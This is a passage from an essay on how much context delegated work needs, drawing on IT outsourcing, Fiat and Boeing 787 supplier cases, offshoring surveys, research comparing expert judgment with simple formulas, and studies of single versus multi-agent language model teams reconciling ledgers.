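| Contract facilitation | Settling everyday problems between users and suppliers |
| Contract monitoring | Holding suppliers to their contracts and to the standards of the market |
| Vendor development | Finding ways for suppliers to contribute more than the contract requires |

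The last four mostly exist because the firm outsources, and they can be expensive. A ten-year deal worth about $700 million took more than 50 person-years to agree. A manager in the defense industry said one business unit had sixteen people working on contracts, six of whom did nothing but monitor suppliers.

Feeny and Willcocks argued that companies should keep architecture planning in-house when they outsource, although those that had recently outsourced commonly assumed their suppliers would do it. A company without its own experts can't tell whether its platform could meet a new demand, which is a problem of context. A supplier also has little reason to suggest a cheaper platform if that would reduce its own revenue, even if it knows everything about the customer.

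Both problems may have affected a large American bank that outsourced its data centers. Its supplier met the contract but delivered none of the extra benefits the two sides had discussed at the start. The bank's contract manager said the supplier had replaced its managers, and the new ones followed only what was written down. The original understanding was lost in that change, but the supplier also had an obvious interest in doing no more than the contract required.

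The people in these in-house jobs needed less context than one might expect. To work well with the marketing department, an IT specialist had to understand its goals, concerns and language, but did not need to know as much about marketing as the marketers did. Feeny and Willcocks suggest that someone who was not an employee and had no ties to the suppliers could plan the architecture under in-house direction. Small companies that hire a part-time finance chief have a similar arrangement. Such an outsider picks up context by working alongside employees, whereas a supplier has to rely on a brief.

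After one energy utility had outsourced its entire IT function, a new chief executive whose plans depended on IT hired a head of IT to rebuild enough of the function to keep those plans possible. But Feeny and Willcocks don't compare results between firms that kept all nine capabilities and firms that didn't, so their list is closer to well-informed advice than to a measured effect. A follow-up, *Implementing Core IS Capabilities*, tracked three organizations that outsourced between 2000 and 2005. The organizations ran into problems when they left capabilities out, and the study stresses keeping enough architecture planning and hands-on technical work.

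### Why engine makers know more than they make

Aircraft engine makers buy many parts from specialists but continue to study how those parts work. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied this practice in the history of engine control systems. They argue that companies need to know more than their own production requires, because the technologies in a product improve at different speeds and the parts can affect one another in ways nobody predicted.

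Suppose an engine maker buys a fuel pump from one supplier and a control computer from another. The computer supplier's next model is ten times as fast, but the pump is unchanged. Both suppliers still meet their specifications, but the new computer may send commands faster than the pump can follow them, and it might also make a lighter pump possible. The specifications were written before the change, so somebody who understands both parts has to notice these effects.

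Prencipe (2000) found that engine makers had deep knowledge of both components and the whole control system. He argues that they need this knowledge to specify, assess, test and integrate the parts they buy. Buyers therefore still need context even when the interface is well designed, at least while the technology is changing.

Brusoni and his colleagues linked looser ties between engine makers and suppliers to the arrival of digital controls in the early 1980s. Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System*, replies that electronic controls were already spreading gradually in the period they classify as analog. This makes it harder to say what loosened the ties, but it doesn't contradict the finding that engine makers know a lot about parts they don't make. It would be more useful to know how an engine maker would have done without this knowledge,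 but so few companies make large jet engines that there are hardly any to compare.

### Fiat's vague specifications

The carmaker Fiat did give up much of this knowledge. *Beyond product architecture* (Becker and Zirpoli, 2011) draws on ten years of research at the company and 77 interviews with managers and engineers at Fiat, its research centers and 16 suppliers. In the 1990s Fiat let suppliers design entire systems, such as brakes, dashboards and air conditioning, and planned to specialize in putting them together. At the peak, suppliers did 85% of the engineering, measured by the value of the car.

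Fiat did this just as electronics were making cars harder to divide into parts that could be designed separately. Engineers could previously design a catalytic converter without knowing much about the engine. Then carmakers added oxygen sensors to the exhaust, and software used their readings to adjust the fuel supply. The engine, exhaust and software now affected one another continuously, so somebody had to understand all three.

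Fiat's project engineers no longer knew enough about the components to write clear specifications. Suppliers worked from vague specifications, the systems performed poorly together, and Fiat paid for expensive redesigns. A Fiat director told the researchers that "you cannot integrate the performance of components you know very little about". Most of the cars performed well by the time they went on sale, but they were late and had trouble breaking even.

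Fiat still employed people who understood the components, but they worked in its research centers. The engineers on the car projects, who dealt with suppliers every day, had only a vague idea of how to design the parts, so they wrote briefs without the context they needed.

*What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by the same two researchers, describes similar trouble at a European carmaker they call Alpha. It distinguishes making parts fit together from making them perform well together. A standard set of bolt holes guarantees that a seat will fit the floor, but how well the seat protects someone in a crash also depends on the belt and the airbag. The article advises companies to keep activities that directly affect a product's performance and to control those that strongly interact with them.

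Fiat cut the suppliers' share of engineering to about 50%, but it had neither the money nor the time to take back all the work it wanted. Instead, it designed all the key systems itself for one car in each market segment. Suppliers could then develop related models by adapting that car's solutions, and Fiat sometimes gave outside engineering firms an entire car to develop. Some projects that would have taken 26 months now took 18 or even 15. Better computer simulation also helped, as the number of prototypes for each new car fell from 215 to 24 over ten years.

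The template is good evidence for splitting work. After Fiat's engineers had designed one car themselves, they could write specifications that let outsiders design several more. But it also shows that designing the first car gave them the context they needed to write good specifications.

### The Boeing 787

Boeing took a bigger risk in 2004 when it launched the 787 Dreamliner, a long-range airliner made largely of carbon fiber. On earlier planes, Boeing had done most of the detailed design and given suppliers drawings to follow. For the 787, it asked roughly 50 partners to design and make their parts, pay some of the development costs and manage their own suppliers. Mitsubishi made the wings, Vought the rear of the body and Spirit AeroSystems the nose. Boeing kept the overall design and expected to join a few large, nearly finished sections at its own plant. In 2007 a director at Vought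 predicted that the program would set the standard for bringing new planes to market faster.

The first sections arrived that year with many parts missing. Boeing's mechanics had to finish work the company had expected suppliers to do, and they sometimes didn't know what was left to do. The nose also didn't line up with the next section. In 2009 a test showed that the structure where the wings meet the body needed strengthening. Mitsubishi had made the wings, and a different company, Fuji, had made the section between them. Boeing postponed the first flight for the fifth time.

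Boeing also often learned of delays and shortages late, because small suppliers reported to larger ones, which then reported to Boeing. *Managing a Global Partnership Model* (Kotha and Srikanth, 2013) treats the program largely as a problem of visibility, meaning how well Boeing could see what its partners were doing and what they knew. In late 2008 Boeing opened a control center to follow suppliers' progress around the clock, which restored some of the context it had lost when it handed the coordination of smaller suppliers to its partners.

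The contracts also caused trouble. In SupplyChainBrain's *Building Boeing's Dreamliner*, business professor Christopher Tang explained that the main suppliers would not get paid until all of them had finished their development work. If each of 50 suppliers had an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, a supplier that did so would have only about a 0.6% chance (0.9^49) of being paid on time, because the other 49 would also have to finish on time. It would have little reason to pay for overtime to meet the deadline, however well it understood the plane. Tang said many suppliers tried to get out of the contract.

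The first airline received its 787 in September 2011, more than three years late. The Seattle Times estimated that the program had cost over $32 billion by then. Boeing had already started taking work back by 2009, when Design News' *What's Causing Huge Delays for the Boeing 787 Dreamliner?* reported that it was buying Vought's plant in South Carolina to regain control of its supply chain. Boeing paid $580 million in cash and let Vought keep money Boeing had advanced. It also bought out both partners in a neighboring plant that joined sections of the body, and promised to design more of the next version itself. For its next new airliner, the 777X, Boeing decided to make the wings in-house. In December 2025 it bought back most of Spirit, which it had sold twenty years earlier, though mainly because of quality problems with a different plane, the 737.

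Dividing the design of an airliner in this way may not always be a mistake. Boeing was using new materials, asking suppliers to make many parts for the first time, and hurrying to compete with Airbus. Tang compared its network of suppliers with Toyota's, which Toyota had spent 50 years improving. Boeing might have had serious delays even if it had done everything itself. *An Integrated Outsourcing Framework* describes the 787 as the most delayed program in the company's history, but the 777X has since been delayed longer. Boeing planned to deliver the first 777X in 2020 and in October 2025 postponed this to 2027.

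Ownership did not fix every interface either. *Lessons from Boeing’s 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX*, from CALCE, an engineering research center at the University of Maryland, links Boeing's loose control of suppliers to recurring defects, including gaps between fuselage sections. But some of the gaps Boeing found in 2020 were between two rear sections that both came from the former Vought plant, which Boeing had owned for eleven years.

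### Complex work at a distance

Cases such as the 787 attract attention because they went badly. *Uncovering the hidden costs of offshoring* (Larsen, Manning and Pedersen, 2013) uses surveys covering 531 projects in which 183 American and European firms moved services such as IT, call centers and engineering abroad. On average, the firms saved 6.7 percentage points less than they had expected, so a firm that expected to cut costs by 30% would have cut them by about 23%. About half the projects met expectations, and a fifth missed them by more than 10 points. The average overstates the typical shortfall because it excludes the few projects that saved more than expected.

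Some firms had hired outside suppliers, and others had moved the work to their own staff abroad. Savings fell short of expectations by an average of 7.9 points with outside suppliers and 5.3 points with the firm's own staff. The shortfall was larger with outside suppliers because firms had expected more from them, while actual savings were about the same in both groups. The difference is therefore not evidence of a penalty for giving work to people with less context.

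Larsen and colleagues found that firms using outside suppliers misjudged costs more when the work was complex or interdependent with their other operations. When firms used their own staff abroad, neither complexity nor interdependence had a significant effect, but the errors grew as firms spread more services and people over more countries. This is consistent with colleagues sharing context that suppliers lack. However, the study measured how well managers predicted costs, not how well anyone did the work, and its statistical model explained only 20% of the variation in errors among outsourced projects.

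In a later survey of Danish and Swedish firms, Larsen found that underestimating costs did less harm when firms had divided the work into well-defined modules, and more harm when they relied on constant communication. Communication can make up for missing context, but the time it takes adds to the cost.

*Integrating distributed work* (Srikanth and Puranam, 2011) offers more hopeful evidence from a survey of 126 business processes that firms had moved abroad. Interdependence with work at home could lower performance, but firms could offset this by dividing the process into modules, communicating more or building common ground, defined as knowledge that people share and know they share. For example, an accountant in Bangalore who trained with the London team may know without asking which invoices London would question. Srikanth and Puranam call this tacit coordination. Unlike tacit knowledge,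 it can rest on things that people could easily write down. Their results also suggest that firms invest less in common ground than they should.

London Business School's *Why coordination not knowledge transfer is the key to successful offshoring* reports Puranam's conclusion that work does not have to be simple or standardized to move abroad, and that "the sky is the limit" if firms coordinate it well. The survey can't establish that much, because firms had already decided which processes were suitable for moving, but it counts against the idea that interdependent work has to stay in one place.

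In *The Firm as a Coordination System* (2014), Srikanth and Puranam studied 60 software projects by interviewing 32 project managers. When everyone worked at the same site, teams from one firm and teams from several firms coordinated in much the same ways. When work was spread across sites, teams from a single firm relied heavily on tacit coordination, which teams from different firms found much harder. They suggest this was because people from different firms lacked a shared history and a common boss.

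This may explain why software suppliers typically keep 20% to 30% of a project's staff near the customer, although wages there are much higher than in India. These employees can learn about the customer in person and explain what they learn to colleagues who already know how they work. The supplier pays those higher wages to turn a difficult handoff between firms into an easier one within its own firm.

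Some firms have also distributed less routine work. *Efficacy of R&D Work in Offshore Captive Centers* surveyed 132 research centers that foreign companies had set up in India for sophisticated projects. Since the companies own the centers, their staff can build up common ground over the years. Kamuriwo and Baden-Fuller's *Knowledge integration using product R&D outsourcing in biotechnology* describes a biotechnology firm that went further and continually outsourced its core research. The work didn't divide cleanly into modules, but the firm reduced the risks partly by treating it as if it did. This firm is an exception to the usual pattern, and the paper compares it with only one other, so the case doesn't show how often this approach works.

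### Cost, incentives and secrecy

Firms outsource work mainly to cut costs, and cost can also stop them from bringing it back. Fiat would have taken back more of its engineering if it could have afforded to. So when a supplier still does a job, that doesn't prove the job can be done with limited context.

Incentives explain much of what firms keep. A firm would want its own people to choose and monitor suppliers even if the suppliers knew everything about its business. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Putting It Together* argues that combining two activities improves accountability if the quality of the earlier one is important but hard to measure. The quality of much executive judgment is important and hard to measure, so a firm might keep that work in-house even if an outsider could do it just as well.

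Secrecy seems to matter less. Larsen and colleagues mention protecting intellectual property as a possible hidden cost of offshoring, but Feeny and Willcocks don't give secrecy as a reason for keeping any of their nine capabilities in-house. Firms also routinely share merger plans with outside lawyers and bankers under confidentiality agreements.

Context is clearly important in some of these cases. At Fiat, the engineers who understood the components worked for the same company as those who couldn't specify them, so a conflict between customer and supplier doesn't explain the vague specifications. The software projects also point to context, because the customers and suppliers who struggled to coordinate at a distance managed well enough when they worked side by side. For the 787, it is much harder to separate the effects of missing context from those of bad contracts and inexperience.

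| Function | What firms did | Likely main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running computer systems | Handed out | Cost and suppliers' expertise |
| Setting the direction of IT | Usually kept, but one utility handed it out and took it back | Context, because IT had to fit the new chief executive's plans |
| Planning the technical architecture | Some handed it out, and others kept it | Context and incentives |
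| Choosing and monitoring suppliers | Kept | Incentives |
| Deciding what kind of car to make | Kept by Fiat | Probably context, since most later choices depend on it |
| Specifying a car's key systems and making them work together | Handed out and partly taken back | Context |
| Developing models based on an existing car | Handed out | Cost, with a template that supplies most of the context |
| Designing large sections of the 787 | Handed out and partly taken back | Context, incentives and inexperience |
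| Coordinating the 787's smaller suppliers | Handed out and partly taken back | Context, because Boeing could not see delays in time |
| Managing offshored software projects | Handed out, with some of the supplier's staff near the customer | Cost, with context supplied in person |

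## Whether whole-picture judgment beats separate assessments

Fiat never delegated the decision about what kind of car to make, and Procter & Gamble's executives made the final choice among the plans for Olay themselves. But firms may leave such choices to people who know the whole business even if those people weigh the facts badly. Since the 1920s, researchers have tested whether an expert who considers everything predicts better than a simple sum of scores. The expert usually predicts only as well or worse, which is some of the best evidence that executive judgment can be split.

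### Experts against formulas

Suppose a firm has test results, interview ratings and references for each job applicant. In *holistic combination*, which psychologists also call clinical, a person or committee considers all of this and forms an overall judgment. In *mechanical combination*, someone applies the same rule to every applicant, such as adding up the scores. The scores may be human impressions, so both methods can start from the same information.

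*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1943 study in which counselors predicted college freshmen's grades no more accurately than a formula did, despite having much more information. The formula used only one aptitude score and the student's high school record. The counselors had aptitude scores, school records, personality tests and an eight-page form about each student, and they also interviewed each one. They did about as well as the formula for women and worse for men.

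The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. By his count, the formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one, and that one should have been counted as a tie. Grove and Meehl later reported on 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64, the experts in 8, and the other 64 were close. The experts usually had more information than the formula, and their experience made little difference. Grove, Zald and colleagues put the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10% in the full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*.

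Research on hiring is closer to executive work. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 25 samples from 17 studies and measured how closely each method's predictions correlated with outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| What people tried to predict | Mechanical | Holistic |
|---|---|---|
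| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Academic grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organizations. For job performance, the gap means that a formula would pick the better of two random applicants about 65% of the time and an expert about 59% (if scores and performance both follow a bell curve). Neither is very accurate. For two of the five outcomes, the formula's advantage disappears under the strictest correction for fitting and testing the formula on the same data.

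### Why adding works

The formula can be simple. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, put the measures on the same scale and added them up. At the University of Oregon, the sum of a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college correlated at 0.48 with professors' later ratings of graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19, though that figure covers only 23 of the 111 students.

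Equal weights do well because the exact weights often matter little. Suppose one director gives growth twice the weight of cost savings, and another does the reverse. If growth and savings are unrelated and vary equally, the two directors' scores still correlate at (2 + 2) ÷ 5 = 0.80, so they will agree about most deals.

Experts also apply their own rules inconsistently. In most studies, a formula that copies how an expert weighed the facts in past cases predicts better than the expert does. When the expert gives one fact special attention in a particular case, the prediction usually gets worse.

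Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded its features and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula based on the features they had recorded did. In another, 43 bank loan officers used financial ratios they had asked for to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified about 44 firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 correctly, and only nine officers did better.

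This sort of division can also work for a public decision. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it caused worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. They named three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each criterion, without having to settle the political argument. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping people than the existing one and less likely to injure them seriously, and the city council adopted it. The ballistics experts needed very little context, but only because the researchers had first separated the technical questions from the political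 ones.

### An acquisition, one chapter at a time

Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) note that employers seldom use mechanical combination despite this evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a compromise for strategic decisions called the mediating assessments protocol. It is meant to delay the overall judgment until people have rated each part of the evidence separately.

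Suppose a board is considering whether to buy a rival. Before the research starts, the deal team lists a few attributes that matter, such as extra revenue, cost savings, hidden liabilities and cultural fit. It writes a chapter on each and ends it by rating how strongly the evidence in that chapter supports or weakens the case for the deal. The team sets each rating without considering how important the topic is or what the other chapters contain.

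A later version of the protocol, which the Uncertainty Project summarizes in *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, assigns the attributes to different people where possible and has them compare the deal with similar past cases. The board then takes the chapters one at a time, and for each one the directors write down their own ratings, discuss them and rate again. Nobody may comment on the deal as a whole until the board has finished every chapter and can see all the ratings together. The directors then discuss it and vote. The exception to this order is a fact such as accounting fraud, which ends the discussion at once.

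| Step | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the attributes | Someone who knows why the firm wants the rival and what could ruin the deal |
| Rating one attribute | A specialist who sees only the evidence on it |
| Comparing the rating with past deals | An analyst who knows little about the firm, once someone has decided which deals are similar |
| Spotting a deal-breaker | A specialist, if someone has said in advance what would count |
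| Displaying the ratings | A clerk |
| Judging the whole deal | Directors who have discussed every chapter |

Limited context can improve the ratings. Lovallo and his co-authors describe a venture capital firm whose staff might be tempted to rate a start-up's managers more highly after an impressive product demonstration. Someone who hasn't seen the demonstration can't make that mistake. People also form an overall impression early and then interpret ambiguous facts to fit it, which is harder to do when each person has only one set of facts.

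The protocol still ends with a holistic judgment, and some evidence supports this. In the 1950s, Kahneman had interviewers in the Israeli army score recruits on six traits. The average of the six scores predicted recruits' performance better than the interviewers' earlier overall impressions had. But an intuitive rating that interviewers made after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the scores worked best. Judging recruits is very different from judging acquisitions, though. The venture capital firm says that the protocol saves time and has led to several better investments, but it will take years to measure the effect.

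Lovallo and his co-authors advise boards not to fix weights for the attributes in advance, partly because executives want room for intuition about "possible interactions among the criteria". Such interactions are a problem for adding up scores, and the product-and-plant example shows when the problem arises.

### Where adding fails

Suppose an analyst wants to give each product and each plant a score, so that the two scores for any pair add up to the firm's profit. Call the scores *s* for the standard product, *c* for the custom product, *m* for the mass plant and *f* for the flexible plant. The two matched pairs, standard with mass and custom with flexible, have a combined score of

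(*s* + *m*) + (*c* + *f*)

and the two mixed pairs have a combined score of

(*s* + *f*) + (*c* + *m*).

The scores for the two matched pairs add up to the same total as the scores for the two mixed pairs, because both sums contain the same four scores. But the matched pairs earn profits of 10 + 14 = 24 and the mixed pairs earn 5 + 4 = 9, so no set of scores can reproduce the profits.

The scores can't even rank the options correctly, whatever weights are used. The standard product earns more in a mass plant, which requires *s* > *c*, but the custom product earns more in a flexible plant, which requires *c* > *s*.

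At best, the analyst can score each choice by its average profit. The custom product then scores 9 against 7.5 for the standard one, and the flexible plant scores 9.5 against 7 for the mass plant, so the highest-scoring choices happen to form the best pair. But if making the custom product in a mass plant lost 10 instead of earning 4, the custom product's average would fall to 2 and the mass plant's to 0. The highest-scoring choices would then be the standard product and the flexible plant. That pair earns 5, less than the 10 the firm already earns, while the best pair still earns 14.

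Interactions don't always cause this much trouble. In one experiment in Dawes's article, the value of a shape was *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, where *i*, *j* and *k* were its three features. The effect of each feature depended entirely on the other two, yet a simple sum of the three correlated at 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for people's estimates. A higher value on any feature always made the shape more valuable, and a sum captures that. Dawes therefore limits his claim to cases where more of each attribute is better whatever the others are.

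Hiring seems to meet this condition. According to Kuncel and colleagues, nobody has documented a case in which a trait that predicted good performance suddenly began to predict bad performance. In the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, formulas that allowed for interactions gained only about two percentage points in accuracy, excluding one unusually large study. In strategy, it is easier to think of choices that help one firm and hurt another. For example, dropping meals suits an airline with one-hour flights but not one that flies overnight to Tokyo.

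A firm can often account for interactions between choices by scoring complete plans instead of scoring each choice separately. For example, a plant manager who estimates the cost of making a custom product in a flexible plant includes the effect of combining the two, because she knows which product and plant to assume.

"Buy the rival" is an incomplete plan in this sense. The chapter on cost savings might be based on the buyer merging the two engineering departments, while the chapter on culture is based on the buyer leaving the rival's engineers alone. Each chapter could deserve a high rating on its own assumption, but the firm can't have both the savings and contented engineers. Rating each chapter only on its own facts makes this conflict harder to notice before the final discussion. The deal team could prevent it by telling everyone at the start to assume the departments will merge, provided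 somebody realizes that the merger affects both chapters.

### Rare choices and unusual facts

Most of the evidence comes from predictions that people make repeatedly and can check fairly soon. A firm may buy a major rival only once in a generation and argue for years about whether it was a good idea. Grove and Meehl say the odds still matter in a single case. Someone forced to play Russian roulette once, for example, should choose the revolver with one bullet over the one with five. This is convincing when people know the odds. For an acquisition, they first have to choose which past deals to compare it with. Grove and Meehl accept that this is a real problem, and choosing well may take a lot of context.

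Comparable deals are too rare for a board to fit the weights to past results. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per attribute to do better than equal ones, so a board with six attributes would need 90 to 120 comparable deals. It could use equal weights without any past deals, but it would still have to know which attributes to include and whether each counts for or against the deal.

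Dawes also addresses the objection that experts might do better at predicting important long-term outcomes. He sees no reason to expect this, since the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and he notes that critics had had 25 years to find an example. This is a fair answer to those who simply assume experts would do better, but few of these studies concerned anything like an acquisition, so the lack of a counterexample is weak evidence about strategy.

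A formula can't account for every unusual fact. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the movies tonight. Anybody who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But people see such exceptions too often, and Kuncel and colleagues report that experts' insights beyond what a formula captures typically add little or nothing to accuracy. It therefore makes sense to list in advance the kinds of facts that should override the scores, as the protocol does with fraud. A specialist needs very little context to watch for facts on the list, but someone has to understand why the firm wanted the deal to recognize a new kind of deal-breaker.

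These studies also don't test how people come up with options. An admissions committee chooses among people who have already applied, but the executives at Procter & Gamble had to think of a more prestigious Olay before anyone could rate the idea.

### AI systems as raters

AI systems can now rate business plans too, which makes it easy to collect many separate assessments. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, had several language models evaluate 60 business models that AI had generated and 60 that people had entered in a competition. Individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased. Combining evaluations across models, assigned roles and prompts by a fixed rule removed much of the inconsistency, as it does with people, and the combined rankings resembled those of human experts.

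In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) used data from a start-up accelerator and a competition, and found that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. Today's models are far more capable than the ones tested. But agreement with experts is a poor standard, because simple sums of separate ratings have often beaten experts' overall impressions. A more useful test would compare both an AI system's overall ratings and the sum of its ratings of separate attributes with how the businesses did.

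### Data that would settle it

The same comparison for human judgment would need records of real strategic decisions, written before anyone knew the results. For each possible acquisition, each specialist in one group would rate a single attribute, seeing only the evidence on it. A second group would read the whole file and rate the same attributes. Directors would forecast the deal's return before and after seeing the ratings. Someone would also note in advance which attributes seemed to depend on one another. Several years later, researchers would compare the ratings, forecasts and notes with the actual return.

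To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as big as the one for job performance, researchers would need about 460 deals for each method, or fewer if they applied both methods to the same deals. No company makes that many large acquisitions, so many buyers would have to share their records. Venture capital firms assess far more companies. Researchers could also learn how some rejected start-ups did, because when one firm turns a start-up down, another often invests. But venture capital firms invest repeatedly, so the results might not apply to a choice that a firm makes once.

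The most informative cases would be those where the directors' final judgment disagreed with the sum of the separate ratings. If the directors did better mainly where someone had noted a strong interaction between attributes beforehand, their judgment would be adding something the separate ratings miss. If they did no better even in those cases, a board could rely on the sum and spend its time choosing which attributes to rate and thinking of better deals.

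## When dividing a task among AI agents helps and when it hurts

Researchers would need hundreds of acquisitions to learn whether directors judge a deal better by considering it whole or by dividing it into parts. AI agents are much easier to test, because the same model can do a task a hundred times alone and a hundred times as a team. An *AI agent* is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools such as web search. Its context is mostly the text of its instructions, the documents it has opened and its own earlier work. Researchers count this text in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word.

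In a typical team of AI agents, a coordinator splits up the task and writes a brief for each worker. A worker sees only its brief and whatever it finds for itself, and the coordinator sees only what the worker sends back. The agents are often copies of one model, so they have the same skills and no competing personal interests. This makes it easier to isolate the effects of missing context in these teams than in outsourcing, where suppliers have interests of their own.

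### Why one agent should win

Suppose one agent has read everything about an acquisition and another has read only the first agent's memo. Whatever the second agent would decide, the first could decide too, by writing the memo and then acting on it alone. If the first agent makes the best use of what it has read, it can't do worse. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state this formally. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* the full context and *M* a message that an agent produces from *C*. Then

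I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I(*Y*; *C*) is how much information *C* carries about *Y*. The result compares what an ideal reader could get out of *C* and *M*, so it favors a real agent only if that agent uses its whole context perfectly.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) extends the argument to any network of agents in which messages don't travel in circles. No such network can beat one ideal decision-maker with the same information. The paper also shows how to measure what a message loses. Suppose the full file on an acquisition implies a 90% chance of success in half of all cases and a 30% chance in the other half, but the memo leaves out whatever distinguishes them. A reader of the memo will always estimate 60%, which is 30 points away from the estimate based on the full file. If the firm scores forecasts by their squared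 error, the memo adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the average error. Even a one-line memo would add no error if its reader arrived at the same probability as someone with the whole file.

Teams of agents can still gain when one agent runs a test or looks up a figure, because this adds information that rereading another agent's draft does not.

Ao and his co-authors also had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, answer 200 multiple-choice questions. Alone, it got 90.7% right. When one agent passed the problem to another in its own words, accuracy fell to 41.2%, and with a chain of five agents it fell to 22.5%, no better than guessing among four options. The questions were short enough to pass on word for word, so agents need not lose this much information when they relay a problem. A chain of three agents got 43.5% right with ordinary messages and 75.2% when the agents passed on probabilities for the answers.

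Tran and Kiela made a fairer comparison by giving single agents and five kinds of team the same number of tokens to think with, on questions that require linking several facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single agents averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the averages were almost equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a chain of agents did better than a single agent, which could no longer make good use of the context.

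### The two costs

Even when nobody scrambles an executive's files like this, a long context can have a similar effect. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models how errors increase as an agent's context grows, and weighs this against what gets lost when a fresh agent takes over.

The attention tax and the handoff tax are measured on the same scale. A step that succeeds with probability *p* has a loss of −ln *p*, so a 1% chance of failure is a loss of about 0.01. Because the probabilities of success multiply over the steps of a task, the losses add up. The *attention tax* at a step is the extra loss from carrying more text than a fresh agent would. The *handoff tax* is the extra loss from starting with a summary instead of the full record, after allowing for the summary being shorter.

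If a fresh agent takes over at every step, a team beats a single agent on a task of *L* steps when

*a*₂ + *a*₃ + … + *a*<sub>L</sub> > (*L* − 1)*h*

where *a*ₜ is the attention tax at step *t* and *h* is the handoff tax. If the attention tax never rises above *h*, the single agent wins however long the task is. If it does rise above *h*, there is one crossover length, and the team wins every task at least that long.

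Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Its instructions take up 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. They assume that the loss at each step is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in the context. A fresh agent with a summary and one transaction has 1,700 tokens in front of it and fails about 1% of the time. A single agent fails 5% of the time by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. The attention tax is therefore

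*a*ₜ = 0.000005 × [400(*t* − 1) − 300]

and they set the handoff tax at 0.02.

At the second transaction the attention tax is only 0.0005, so the handoff hurts more than it helps. Each handoff from the twelfth transaction on is a net gain, but the team doesn't recover the losses from its first ten handoffs until the 22nd transaction.

The team can do better by handing off less often. Longer turns mean fewer summaries but more text in each agent's context. In a long task with these numbers, the best turn length is about √(2 × 0.02 ÷ 0.002) ≈ 4.5 transactions, where 0.002 is how much the attention tax grows per transaction. The table shows the chance of getting a whole ledger right.

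| Transactions | One agent | New agent every transaction | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

If a long context did no harm, handing work from one agent to another would only hurt, and the theorems favoring a single agent hold in that case. The task length at which dividing the work starts to help is longer for models that cope better with long contexts and shorter for models that write better summaries.

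### A test with real ledgers

Anchan and Sen then had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, reconcile ledgers. Some transactions released or reversed an earlier one but identified it only by number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a note from the previous agent. An agent working alone got 2.7% of steps wrong with fewer than 2,000 tokens in its context and 71% wrong with more than 36,000. To measure the handoff tax, they stopped agents partway and continued each ledger twice, once from the full history and once from a note.

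From these measurements, they calculated that a team with five transactions per agent should start to outperform a single agent when a ledger reaches ten transactions. They then compared the two on 100 ledgers at each of three longer lengths. The figures below show the percentage of ledgers without a mistake. They exclude percentage fees, because agents get those wrong whenever the balance is already wrong.

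| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The team won each time, and every prediction was within 9 percentage points. This is good evidence that long contexts can make splitting worthwhile, but weaker evidence for the crossover. Anchan and Sen ran no ledgers short enough that the single agent would be expected to win, and their estimate of ten transactions could plausibly have been anything from 6 to 27. They also settled the details of the analysis after all the runs had finished.

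The notes were also easy to write, because no transaction referred back more than twelve places and the instructions told each agent to list the last twelve. A manager who takes over a negotiation has no guarantee that the notes include everything they will need.

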